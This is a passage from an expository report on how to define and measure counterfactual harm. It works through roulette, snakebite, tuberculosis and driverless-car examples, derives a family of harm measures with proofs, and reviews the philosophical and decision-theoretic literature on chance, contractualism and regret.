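"Identifiable" cannot mean that somebody could name the victims, because in the snakebite case nobody knows who has which condition. In another of their examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but it can choose to lose those whose number is divisible by 7 instead. The company could list the customers it would lose because of the change. Yet Gelman and Mikhaeil say it could make sense to treat this case like roulette, because the customers who stay and the customers who leave don't differ in any way that matters.

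The test is whether the trait that separates the winners from the losers is relevant to our reason for caring about harm. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that the answer depends on the motive behind the rule, and they consider this a strength. But the snakebite case remains in doubt, because if a gene affects only the response to one antidote, it is hard to see why it should matter more than a Social Security number. Gelman and Mikhaeil expect that the groups in real populations would usually differ in relevant ways.

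Gelman and Mikhaeil's last example mixes the two kinds of variation. Some patients' headaches are migraines that never respond to the current treatment, while other headaches respond with some probability. A new treatment works for some migraines but is less effective against other headaches. Gelman and Mikhaeil would treat the type of headache as a fixed fact about the patient, even if the doctor doesn't know it, and would treat whether the other headaches respond as chance.

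Suppose, for example, that half the patients have migraines, and that the current pill relieves no migraines but 60% of other headaches. The new pill relieves 30% of migraines and 50% of other headaches. Switching to it raises the share of patients who get relief from 30% to 40%.

If we average within each type before comparing, migraine patients gain 30 points and the others lose 10. Across all patients, the benefit is 0.15 and the harm is 0.05. That ratio of three to one satisfies Christy and Kowalski's rule. If we instead compare the two pills for each patient separately, treating a patient's responses to them as independent, 15% of all patients lose relief they would have had and 25% gain it, so the rule rejects the new pill.

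### One family of definitions

These calculations differ only in how much we average over before comparing. The derivation below, which is not from any of the papers, uses this difference to put the two definitions of harm on a single scale.

As before, let D = U(default) − U(action), the loss from the action in one realisation. Let G be the information we hold fixed, such as each patient's type of headache. G sorts the realisations into groups, and E[D | G] is the average loss within a group. Define

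H(G) = E[max(0, E[D | G])]

We find the average loss in each group, count an average gain as zero, then average over the groups.

If G contains nothing, there is only one group, and H(G) = max(0, E[D]), which is expectation-based harm. If G contains everything, each realisation is its own group, and H(G) = E[max(0, D)], which is per-realisation harm. Other choices of G give values in between. If G is the type of headache, H(G) is the 0.05 calculated above. If G is what researchers recorded about a trial's patients before treatment, and the outcome is either good or bad, H(G) is the lower limit that Kallus derived for the fraction harmed. Researchers can therefore identify H(G) from a trial for any G they recorded beforehand.

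Harm never falls as G becomes finer. To prove this, take one group and split it into subgroups with shares w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to 1, and average losses d₁, d₂ and so on. The group's average loss is Σ wᵢdᵢ, so before the split its harm is

max(0, Σ wᵢdᵢ)

After the split, its harm is

Σ wᵢ max(0, dᵢ)

By Jensen's inequality, as before, the second expression is never smaller than the first. Averaging over all the groups gives H(G) ≤ H(G′) whenever G′ is finer than G. H(G) and H(G′) are equal only if no group contains both losing and gaining subgroups.

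We can define the benefit B(G) in the same way, by counting the average gains. Richens and colleagues' theorem then holds for every G:

B(G) − H(G) = E[U(action)] − E[U(default)]

So finer information adds equally to harm and benefit. If harm counts 1 + λ times as much as benefit, the action's score is

gain in expected utility − λH(G)

which can only fall as G becomes finer. Christy and Kowalski's rule uses half of this score, with λ = 1. In roulette, the gain in expected utility is 1/42. With nothing held fixed, half the score is ½ × (1/42 − 0) = 1/84. With both spins held fixed, it is ½ × (1/42 − 5/42) = −1/21. These are the two numbers in Gelman and Mikhaeil's paper.

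If the decision-maker knows G and chooses the action with the higher expected utility in each group, H(G) is zero, as Kallus's lower limit was. A harm penalty can therefore change the decision of an expected-utility maximiser only if G includes something that the decision-maker doesn't know or can't act on, such as the snakebite patients' genes.

This table gives H(G) for each case under three choices of G.

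| Case | Nothing held fixed | Facts settled before the choice held fixed | Everything held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette, neither gun spun yet | 0 | 0 | 5/42 |
| Roulette, six-chamber gun already spun | 0 | 5/42 | 5/42 |
| Snakebite | 0 | 5/42 | 5/42 |
| Social Security numbers | 0 | 5/42 | 5/42 |
| Headaches | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Gelman and Mikhaeil's verdicts on roulette, the snakebite and headaches match the middle column, but their verdict on Social Security numbers matches the first.

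In the second row, a variation on their game, somebody has already spun the six-chamber gun but nobody has looked at where it stopped. The player has a 5/6 chance of being safe with it, and in that case switching would bring a 1/7 risk of death, so the harm is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Under a rule that holds settled facts fixed, the player could therefore switch before the spin but not afterward, although the risks are 1/6 and 1/7 in both cases. Most players would surely find that absurd, which counts against using the middle column as a general policy.

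### Would the other cylinder have stopped on the bullet?

The last column assumes there is a fact to hold fixed about where the six-chamber gun's cylinder would have stopped. If the player switches, nobody spins that gun, so there may be no such fact.

The philosopher Hájek argues in *Most Counterfactuals are False* that if coin tosses are truly a matter of chance, nothing settles how a coin that is never tossed would have landed. On his view, the claim "if the coin were tossed, it would land heads" is therefore false.

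He supports this with two stories from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, and someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. One brother insists it landed heads and the other insists it landed tails, and one of them must be right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the brothers argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker says neither is right, and Hájek adds that both are wrong. The gun that someone has already spun is like the first story, and the unspun gun is like the second.

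Hájek argues that high probabilities make no difference. If we say that a coin with a one-in-a-million chance of tails would land heads, we have to say the same about every toss in a series of 100 million, and so conclude that the coin would never land tails. But such a series should produce about 100 tails, and the probability of none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

If he is right, we cannot say that a player who dies with the seven-chamber gun would have lived with the six-chamber one, only that the player would have had a 5/6 chance of living. In that case, the spins cannot be part of G, and switching does no harm.

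But the argument applies far beyond guns. According to quantum mechanics, a person who jumps has a tiny chance of not coming down, so Hájek concludes that "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false too. Real antidotes never work with certainty, so it would also be false to say that any particular patient would have lived. Per-realisation harm, read strictly, would then almost never occur, even when everyone agrees that somebody was hurt. The family of definitions avoids this problem because E[D | G] can be calculated from probabilities alone. If a patient's genes give her a 99.999% chance of survival with the old antidote and a 0.001% chance with the new one, her loss is 0.99998, which is practically the same as for a certain death.

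The best reply to Hájek is Kocurek's *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, which argues that such statements are unsettled, but that this does not make them false. Likewise, nothing yet determines how tomorrow's coin toss will land, but "it will land heads" may still turn out to be true. Hájek answers that events eventually settle a claim about the future, but never settle a claim about how an untossed coin would have landed. Kocurek accepts this difference but doubts that it makes the claim about the untossed coin false.

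He also attacks the logic of the sceptical argument, which relies on the principles that "it would" conflicts with "it could have failed to" and that any outcome with some chance of happening could happen. He shows that these lead to absurd conclusions when combined with a few modest rules of inference. On his own account, most ordinary counterfactuals are unsettled, so we can give "the player would have lived" a probability of 5/6 rather than dismiss it as false. The harm of 5/42 is then at least meaningful, though it doesn't follow that anyone should act on it.

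Some philosophers go further and hold that there are basic, unknowable facts about how chance events would have gone. Khoo (2022), in *No fact of the middle*, objects that we would then often not know whether regret was fitting, yet in some of these cases we clearly do.

Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, asks what this means for what we ought to do. One meaning of "ought" is what an all-knowing well-wisher would want you to do, and another is what you have most reason to do. He argues that these can conflict, as they seem to in roulette. Suppose the player will switch and the new cylinder will stop on the bullet. A well-wisher who knew this would want the player to keep the old gun, with its 5/6 chance of survival. But the player has most reason to switch, because the new gun is safer and nothing yet settles where either cylinder will stop. The snakebite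 case has no such conflict, because a well-wisher could read the patient's genes and want her to have the antidote that works.

Even so, the answer doesn't seem to depend on physics. Gelman notes that we treat the roll of a die as random even though, in theory, someone with enough information could predict it fairly well. The spin of a revolver's cylinder may be predictable in the same way, so there could be a fact about where a particular flick of the thumb would have stopped it. But the player would still have just as much reason to switch guns.

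### Complaints about risks and complaints about outcomes

According to T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, a theory in moral philosophy, an act is permissible only if we can justify it to each person it affects. Contractualists disagree about what determines the strength of a person's complaint against a risky act. On the *ex ante* view it is the risk she faces, and on the *ex post* view it is how things turn out for her. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, classifies Johann Frick's paper "Contractualism and Social Risk" as ex ante.

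On the usual ex ante view, the snakebite case is no different from roulette. As far as anyone can tell, each patient has a 1/6 chance of dying with the current antidote and a 1/7 chance with the new one. The new antidote improves everyone's prospects, so nobody can object to it.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against relying on prospects in this way. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment, which has a utility of 0.8. The second leaves one child with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight. The second medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so it is better for both in prospect.

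Teresa gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. She would choose the equal medicine if she knew that Bill would get the severe impairment, and also if she knew that Adam would. So she knows what she would choose with full information, even though she doesn't have it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the equal medicine now. Their general principle is that if you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, you should rank them that way before you know which state is actual.

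Teresa could defend the gamble by saying that a guardian of either child who knew only what she knew would have agreed to it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that such a guardian would agree only out of ignorance. A better guardian would know more, and if each child had a fully informed guardian, one of the guardians would object.

The best reply is that a fair chance is valuable in itself. If the gamble leaves Bill with the severe impairment, he still had the same chance of perfect sight as Adam. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that this may matter and could even make the gamble the better choice. But Teresa can include it in her description of each outcome, so their principle still holds.

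They also make an exception for agents. If Adam and Bill had each hired Teresa to act in his expected interest, she might have good reason to choose the gamble they both prefer. A doctor with one patient has a similar role. Public officials partly share that role, but they also have to consider who ends up worst off. In 2009, an American task force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged the expected harms to each woman to be slightly greater than the benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think officials shouldn't treat a small expected gain to everyone as a sufficient reason for a policy that leaves some people much worse off.

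The principle doesn't help with one person playing roulette. With full information, we would sometimes prefer the old gun and sometimes the new one, so no ranking holds in every state. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument has no force when only one person's interests are at stake. The same is true of one snakebite patient whose genes nobody knows. Gelman and Mikhaeil treat that patient as equivalent to a whole population, but there is a good reason not to. A single patient bears both the added risk and the reduced one and is safer overall with the new antidote, whereas giving it to a population causes some people to die and saves others.

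With 42 patients in the exact proportions of the example, the principle does apply. Someone who counts a death caused as twice as bad as a death prevented is good would refuse the new antidote, whoever the patients were, because it causes five deaths and prevents only six. By the principle, that person should also refuse without knowing who the patients are. But the double weight needs a separate justification. Teresa cares about how badly off people end up, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that their examples don't involve imposing harm on anyone. By her standard the new antidote is better, because six people end up dead instead of seven. Judging by final outcomes therefore differs from judging by per-realisation harm, which also requires asking what would have happened to each person otherwise.

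### Chance and ignorance

Steuwer defends a position between the two views, in which chance weakens a complaint but ignorance does not. He uses examples from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In *Dust*, a government can save millions of people from a comet in one of two ways. In the first, a man in Florida loses his leg. The second releases dust over California that will kill exactly one of its 40 million residents, a person with a certain genetic predisposition. In *Wheel*, the second option is different: the government spins a giant, truly random roulette wheel, and the ball kills whichever Californian it hits.

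Steuwer thinks the government should spare the Californian with the predisposition in *Dust* but may spin the wheel in *Wheel*. Each named Californian faces a risk of one in 40 million in both cases, which on its own seems too small to outweigh a lost leg. But he argues that in *Dust*, the person with the predisposition already exists and is certain to die if the government releases the dust. That person therefore has a full complaint, even though nobody can say who it is, whereas in *Wheel* there is no such person until the ball falls.

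Within the family, he holds fixed whatever is settled before the choice. This gives the snakebite patients a full complaint and the roulette player none, as Gelman and Mikhaeil wanted, without his having to decide which traits are relevant. For the same reason, he would have to give a full complaint to people whose fate depended on their Social Security numbers. His view also gives the player a complaint about leaving a gun that somebody has already spun. That complaint would count against a choice that makes the player, the only person involved, safer.

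Otsuka judges *Wheel* the same way as *Dust*, since in both we know somebody will die. Steuwer doubts that this certainty matters so much. If a coin toss will harm one of two people and benefit the other unless the coin lands on its edge, harm is not quite certain, but surely the tiny chance of harming nobody makes no important difference. In a third example, *Guns*, a separate random device gives each Californian a one-in-40-million chance of death. The expected number of deaths is still one, but the chance that anyone dies is only about 63%. Someone who judges by outcomes has to say whether this lower chance makes the act easier to justify.

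*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view, which looks only at the risks people face beforehand, also cannot explain why we owe compensation to the victims of risky activities that we were right to permit. If nobody had a complaint beforehand, it is unclear what the compensation is for. One answer is to use different information when deciding whether to permit a risk and whether to compensate for it. Before the spin, we hold nothing fixed and let the player switch to the seven-chamber gun. If that gun then kills the player, we hold that result fixed and find a loss of 5/6, the chance of survival that the old gun offered. That figure doesn't require any fact about where the old gun's cylinder would have stopped.

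## Three tuberculosis treatments that beat one another in a circle

Gelman and Mikhaeil compared two guns or two antidotes, and their players and patients either lived or died. Sawant and Stensrud consider three treatments and six possible outcomes. In their invented example, published online in December 2025, the second treatment passes a harm test against the first, and the third passes the same test against the second, but the third fails it against the first. A doctor who follows the test through two trials therefore ends up with a treatment that is worse than doing nothing by the same test.

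The patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that causes no illness yet but may later become active and kill. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are:

1. death from tuberculosis within a year
2. tuberculosis that resists even strong antibiotics
3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. latent tuberculosis, as before
5. a full cure with some side effects
6. a full cure without side effects

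Strong antibiotics cause nausea, so many patients don't keep to the course, and their infections become resistant. Weak antibiotics cause no nausea but usually fail to clear the infection.

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 stay latent (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get the most resistant form (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get the less resistant form (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

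A new treatment replaces the current one if it leaves at least as many people better off as worse off. This test does not account for how much better or worse off they are.

The first trial compares strong antibiotics with no treatment. Half of patients recover on strong antibiotics and do better than they would have untreated, since outcome 5 beats both 1 and 4. The other half get the most resistant form, which is better only for those who would have died untreated. If p is the share of all patients who get the resistant form but would have died untreated, strong antibiotics help 1/2 + p of patients. Only 1/6 of patients die untreated, so p is between 0 and 1/6. Strong antibiotics therefore help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, and the doctor switches to them.

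The second trial compares weak antibiotics with strong ones. Half of patients would get the most resistant form on strong antibiotics, and all of them do better on weak ones. Patients who would recover on either drug also do better on weak ones, because they avoid the side effects. This second group is at most 1/6 of patients, so weak antibiotics also help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, and the doctor switches again.

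But untreated patients do better than patients on weak antibiotics whenever the choice is between staying latent (4) and getting the less resistant form (3). The only exceptions are the 1/6 who would die untreated and the 1/6 who would recover on weak antibiotics. These groups may overlap completely or not at all, so together they make up between 1/6 and 1/3 of patients. No treatment is therefore better than weak antibiotics for at least 2/3 of patients, and perhaps for as many as 5/6. (All three ranges are Fréchet bounds, like the limits on harm in a drug trial.)

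### Dice and patients

Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from a 1972 paper by the statistician Colin Blyth and from later work on *non-transitive dice*. A relation is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The three treatments behave like three dice with these faces:

- None: 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4
- Strong: 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5
- Weak: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6

If a patient's outcomes under the three treatments are independent, like separate rolls of a die, we can calculate exact probabilities instead of ranges. Strong antibiotics beat no treatment with probability 1/2 + (1/6 × 1/2) = 7/12. Weak antibiotics beat strong ones with probability 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/6) = 7/12. No treatment beats weak antibiotics with probability 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36.

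Independence isn't needed for the circle. In an appendix, Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which patients who do well on one treatment tend to do well on the others, as one might expect if some people are simply healthier. One entry is a slip that would have weak antibiotics fully cure half of all patients instead of a sixth. With that entry corrected, the outcomes of every six patients are:

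| Patients | Untreated | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Strong antibiotics beat no treatment for four of the six, weak antibiotics beat strong ones for four, and no treatment beats weak antibiotics for four. This table gives the whole joint distribution of potential outcomes, so the circle remains even for a doctor who knows exactly how many patients of each type there are.

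The *win ratio*, a statistic used in real trials, can also rank treatments in a circle. It compares every patient on a new drug with every patient in the control group, then divides the number of comparisons the drug wins by the number it loses. In *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints*, Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues (2025) point out that the trials behind American approvals of the heart drugs tafamidis and acoramidis used statistics of this kind. They give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a win ratio of 1.25. In the tuberculosis trials, the win ratios would be 1.4 for strong antibiotics over none, 1.4 for weak over strong, and about 2.3 for none over weak.

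The win ratio compares different patients, whereas per-realisation harm compares the same patient under two treatments, so they can give opposite results. Thomsen and colleagues imagine three patients who would score 1, 3 and 5 on a new drug and 6, 2 and 4 without it. The drug is better for two of the three, but it wins only three of the nine comparisons between patients. When Thomsen and colleagues read the numbers in their circle example as outcomes for the same three patients, each treatment still beats the next for two of the three.

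### Expected utility depends on the scale

Expectation-based harm can't produce a circle, because it ranks the treatments by a single number, their expected utility. But it requires a utility for each outcome, and Sawant and Stensrud try three utility scales.

| | First scale | Second scale | Third scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities of outcomes 1 to 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 |
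| None | 3.5 | 4.17 | 6.67 |
| Strong antibiotics | 3.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3.5 | 5 | 5.83 |

The first scale makes the treatments equal. The second puts both kinds of cure far above any kind of infection, which favours strong antibiotics. The third puts latent tuberculosis close to a cure, which reverses the order of the treatments. All three scales rank the outcomes in the same order, and Sawant and Stensrud say that a suitable scale can produce any order of the treatments.

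The expectation-based rule is consistent once someone has fixed the scale, but in this example its ranking of the treatments depends entirely on that scale. Counting is appealing partly because it doesn't need one. Nearly everyone would agree on the order of the six outcomes, but doctors and patients could reasonably disagree about whether latent tuberculosis is worth 5 or 8 on a scale of 10. Sawant and Stensrud leave the choice of scale to existing methods for measuring utility, such as the quality-adjusted life years that health economists use.

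### Counting harms and measuring them

One of the two patients in the second row of the table of six shows where the circle comes from. Her outcome is 4 with no treatment, 5 with strong antibiotics and 3 with weak antibiotics. If she moves from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, then back to no treatment, she gains one step, loses two and gains one. A rule that only counts gains and losses scores this as two to one in favour, even though she ends where she started. The same is true of all six patients, who differ only in which move brings the loss.

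Sawant and Stensrud give essentially this explanation. Saving one patient from death with strong antibiotics counts as much as sparing another some nausea with weak antibiotics.

Giving harm more weight can break this circle, but any fixed ratio of people helped to people harmed still allows a longer one. If the doctor requires more than two people helped for each one harmed, strong antibiotics fail the test against no treatment in every possible population. But suppose ten treatments and ten patients are each numbered 0 to 9, and treatment k gives patient i an outcome of k + i, minus 10 if the sum is 10 or more. Each treatment is better than the one before it for nine of the ten patients, and treatment 0 is better than treatment 9 for nine of the ten. A doctor who required nine people helped for each one harmed would still accept every switch.

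The objection therefore defeats any rule that chooses among several treatments by counting the people they harm. The "harm rate" of Li and colleagues and the "fraction negatively affected" that Kallus studied are both counts of this kind. Sawant and Stensrud treat the count as the standard definition of counterfactual harm and cite Richens and colleagues among those who use it. But the formula Richens and colleagues proposed measures the size of each loss. When the only outcomes are life and death, every loss is the same size, so counting and measuring give the same result. The results differ when some outcomes are only slightly worse than others.

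### Why measured harm cannot go round in a circle

None of these papers addresses whether circles can arise when harm is measured by size. The following proof, worked out for this report, shows that they can't.

Suppose someone considers changing from A to B. In each realisation, let g be the gain, U(B) − U(A), which is negative for a loss. A harm-averse agent gives losses 1 + λ times the weight of gains, so it values the gain at

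f(g) = g if g is positive, and (1 + λ)g if g is negative

This is the same as saying that f(g) is the smaller of g and (1 + λ)g. The value of the change is the average over all realisations:

W(A→B) = E[f(U(B) − U(A))] = expected benefit − (1 + λ) × expected harm

The agent accepts the change if W is positive. Since f(g) is never larger than g, every change it accepts raises expected utility, so a series of accepted changes can never lead back to where it started.

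A further property, transitivity, takes slightly more work. If the agent would change from A to B and from B to C, would it also change directly from A to C? The function f is concave, meaning that it bends downward, and it scales with its argument, so that doubling a gain or loss doubles its value. Every function with both properties is *superadditive*:

f(a + b) ≥ f(a) + f(b)

We can check this directly for f. Both a and (1 + λ)a are at least f(a), and both b and (1 + λ)b are at least f(b). Adding these inequalities shows that a + b and (1 + λ)(a + b) are both at least f(a) + f(b). The smaller of these two sums is f(a + b), so f(a + b) is at least f(a) + f(b).

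Now let a be the gain from A to B in some realisation and b the gain from B to C. Their sum is the gain from A to C in that realisation. Averaging the inequality over all realisations gives

W(A→C) ≥ W(A→B) + W(B→C)

If both terms on the right are positive, so is the one on the left. A series of changes that such an agent accepts therefore cannot lead it to an option it would have refused if offered directly. The proof also works for every definition in the family H(G) in the previous section, provided G stays the same, because average gains within a group add up in the same way.

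The second proof requires all the options to share one set of realisations. Suppose A pays $100 if a coin lands heads, B pays $101 and C pays $102. An analyst who assumes one shared coin will accept the changes from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. But if the analyst assumes a shared coin for A and B, and for B and C, but separate coins for A and C, the change from A to C has an expected benefit of $26 and an expected harm of $25. The analyst will refuse that change if λ is above 0.04. Someone who combines several two-way trials could make this mistake by choosing a convenient assumption for each trial. The mistake still wouldn't create a circle, since the first proof doesn't depend on how the outcomes are related.

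### The starting point decides

The drawback of avoiding circles in this way is that a harm-averse agent may refuse to change from A to B and also refuse to change from B to A.

With the first scale and the six patients in the table, every switch between treatments either makes four patients better off by one unit each and two worse off by two units each, or makes four worse off by one unit each and two better off by two units each. Total benefit and total harm are both four units, so any λ above zero rules out all six switches, and the doctor keeps whichever treatment is already in use. The same happens in Russian roulette, where an agent that won't give up a six-chamber gun for a safer one also won't switch back once it has the safer one.

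The second scale makes the treatments unequal, but the starting point still matters. For the same six patients, the averages are:

| Change | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to strong | 2.5 | 0.67 | 3.75 |
| None to weak | 1.5 | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| Weak to strong | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.5 |

If λ is 2, a change of treatment needs three units of benefit per unit of harm. A hospital that gives no treatment will adopt strong antibiotics. A hospital that already gives weak antibiotics will keep them, although strong ones would raise expected utility from 5 to 6. The two hospitals end up with different treatments even though they have identical patients, the same evidence and the same values.

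The harm-penalised utility that Richens and colleagues proposed, U − λh, looks different because it measures the harm of every option against one fixed default. Each option then gets a number, so the ranking is always transitive. But a different default produces different numbers. With λ = 2 and the second scale, they are:

| Default | None | Strong | Weak | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17 | 4.67 | 3.67 | Strong, none, weak |
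| Strong | −0.83 | 6 | 1.67 | Strong, weak, none |
| Weak | 1.17 | 4.67 | 5 | Weak, strong, none |

Weak antibiotics can rank first, second or last. If the default is the standard of care, as Sawant and Stensrud assume, it also changes over time, because each treatment doctors adopt becomes the standard for judging the next. The proof shows that such a sequence never returns to an earlier treatment, but it may stop at one with lower expected utility than an available alternative.

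### Regret, and choosing without a default

One might hope to remove the default by treating the options alike, charging each for the harm it does compared with the other. For a penalty proportional to the loss, this removes harm aversion altogether. The score of A minus the score of B is then

E[U(A) − U(B)] + λ(E[max(0, U(A) − U(B))] − E[max(0, U(B) − U(A))])

The bracketed term after λ is expected benefit minus expected harm, which equals the gain in expected utility. The whole expression is therefore (1 + λ) times that gain, so the agent makes the same choices it would make if it ignored harm.

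A penalty can still affect the choice if it grows faster than the loss, as in the regret theory that Koch and colleagues used to explain people's choices between gambles. David Bell proposed one version of the theory in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed another that year. Suppose, for simplicity, that regret grows with the square of the difference. In the table of six patients, with the first scale, changing from no treatment to strong antibiotics brings four gains that count as 1 each and two losses that count as 4 each, so the person prefers no treatment. By the same calculation, they prefer strong antibiotics to weak ones, and weak ones to no treatment. These preferences again form a circle, but in the opposite direction, because large differences now count for too much instead of too little.

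Circles like this one arise more generally. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, argued that regret-based preferences must be intransitive whenever they depart from expected utility. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found counterexamples to a proposition in that paper, so the original argument has to be used with care. Koch and colleagues state a related result, which they also trace to later work by Giacomo Lanzani. If a utility treats the two options in each pair alike, choices are transitive for all possible gambles, however their outcomes are related, only when the utility splits into two parts. One part depends only on the outcome of the chosen option. The other may depend on both outcomes but is the same whichever option the person chooses, so it can't affect the choice. The result doesn't apply to the harm-averse agent in the proof,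 because that agent treats one option differently, as the default.

Koch and colleagues give two answers to the tuberculosis example. The first treats taking strong antibiotics when the alternative is no treatment as a different option from taking them when the alternative is weak antibiotics. This makes the three preferences logically consistent, but a doctor with all three treatments available still can't use them to decide which one to prescribe.

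Their second answer is that the doctor should compare all three treatments at once, with a utility that may depend on all three potential outcomes. Each treatment then has one expected value, so the ranking within that fixed set is transitive. However, the ranking of two treatments may depend on which other treatments are in the set. Suppose outcomes are independent and we score each treatment by the average number of others it beats. Giving no treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics score 1 and weak antibiotics score 0.89. Without weak antibiotics, which rank last, strong antibiotics would rank first, beating no treatment by 7/12 to 5/12.

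### How much transitivity counts for

Sawant and Stensrud conclude that the usual notion of counterfactual harm is "inadequate as a decision criterion in non-binary settings". They note that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from axioms that include transitivity, and that intransitive choices can be a sign of irrationality. The standard illustration is the *money pump*, in which someone with circular preferences pays a trader a small fee for each swap to an option they prefer, going round the circle until their money runs out.

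This threat is less serious than it sounds. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, extended their theory to choices among more than two actions and showed that a person with circular pairwise preferences need not fall into the trap. Such preferences may also be rare in people. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, measured each subject's preferences, then gave that person choices for which regret theory predicted a circle, and found only a few circles. This is evidence against regret theory as a description of how people choose, but it doesn't show how a doctor or a program should choose.

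Even without a money pump, a medical rule has a serious fault if two rounds of apparent improvement can leave patients with a treatment that ranks below the original under the same rule. This is a good reason not to count harms when there are several treatments and outcomes differ in severity. Measured harm and expectations both avoid circles and both need a utility scale, so the circle gives no reason to prefer expectations. Someone who prefers them has to object instead to measured harm's dependence on the starting point.

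That objection has some force in the case of the two hospitals. Patients already taking the weak antibiotics have something to lose, which is a possible defense of the hospital that keeps using them. But a new patient isn't taking anything yet, and the standard of care is only what the hospital gave other people. It is hard to explain to her why she should get a treatment that is worse on average than the one across town.

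Both hospitals could agree to use no treatment as the default. With λ = 2 and the second scale, they would both choose strong antibiotics. But if strong antibiotics ran out, both would send patients home untreated instead of giving them weak ones, and expected utility would be 4.17 instead of 5.

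## A driverless car and the choice of what to compare with

A driverless car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead. It could alert Bob, the driver, but its makers allow drivers ten seconds to react, and the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence instead, which injures Bob. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured both drivers much more severely. Bob says the car harmed him, because he claims that if it had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again unhurt.

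Beckers and colleagues open their paper with this example. They give Bob a utility of 1 if he escapes injury, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. If the default action is to do nothing, steering into the fence does no harm and brings a benefit of 0.5. Suppose instead that the default is to alert Bob, and that his own manoeuvre would work three times in ten and otherwise end with him hitting the stationary car. Steering into the fence then has a per-realisation harm of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Its expectation-based harm is zero, because alerting Bob has an expected utility of 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 from hitting the fence.

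The two definitions disagree under one default action and agree under the other, and neither specifies which default to use. Beckers and colleagues compare Bob's outcome with a level of well-being instead of using a default action, and they apply a broader test of what caused that outcome.

### A default utility

Their definition applies within a single realisation. An act harms a person if:

1. her outcome is worse than the *default utility*, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm; and
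2. doing this act rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The first condition separates harming people from failing to help them. In a standard philosophical example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the simple comparative account Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues set the default at Robin's utility without the clubs, so keeping them doesn't count as harm. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, at the start of every season, Beckers and colleagues would set the default higher and count the omission as harm. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where waiters don't expect one.

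Richens and colleagues reach the same verdicts by changing the default action. Keeping the clubs is the default for a friend, but not for a shop clerk whose customer has already paid for them.

The two kinds of default give different results when the default action itself goes badly. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than her illness. If the guidelines set the default action, the doctor's act is the default, so its harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues think this is clearly wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that zero only means the act was no worse than itself, and that we should compare the drug with no treatment to measure its effect on her.

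The amount of harm in a realisation, as defined in *Quantifying Harm* by the same three authors, is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where u is the utility of the actual outcome, d is the default utility, and u′ is the utility of the best outcome that an alternative act would have caused. The minimum prevents the formula from blaming people for missing a standard they couldn't reach. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. Alice has only $5 in cash, and the restaurant doesn't accept tips by card. If she leaves all $5, she does no harm. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

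Beckers and colleagues don't say how to choose the default utility. They imagine a program that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do but misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. Her family compares her outcome with the one she would have had if a doctor had read the scan, while the hospital compares it only with the outcomes possible under its policy of using the program. Under the definition, the family and the hospital disagree about the default, but the definition doesn't determine which default to use.

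### Robbed before the next robber

The second condition depends on what it means to cause an outcome. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Eve is a back-up cause, so if we only compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, Alice did Bob no harm. Philosophers call this *preemption*. In a military version from Beckers and colleagues, a drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have attacked it and killed everyone there.

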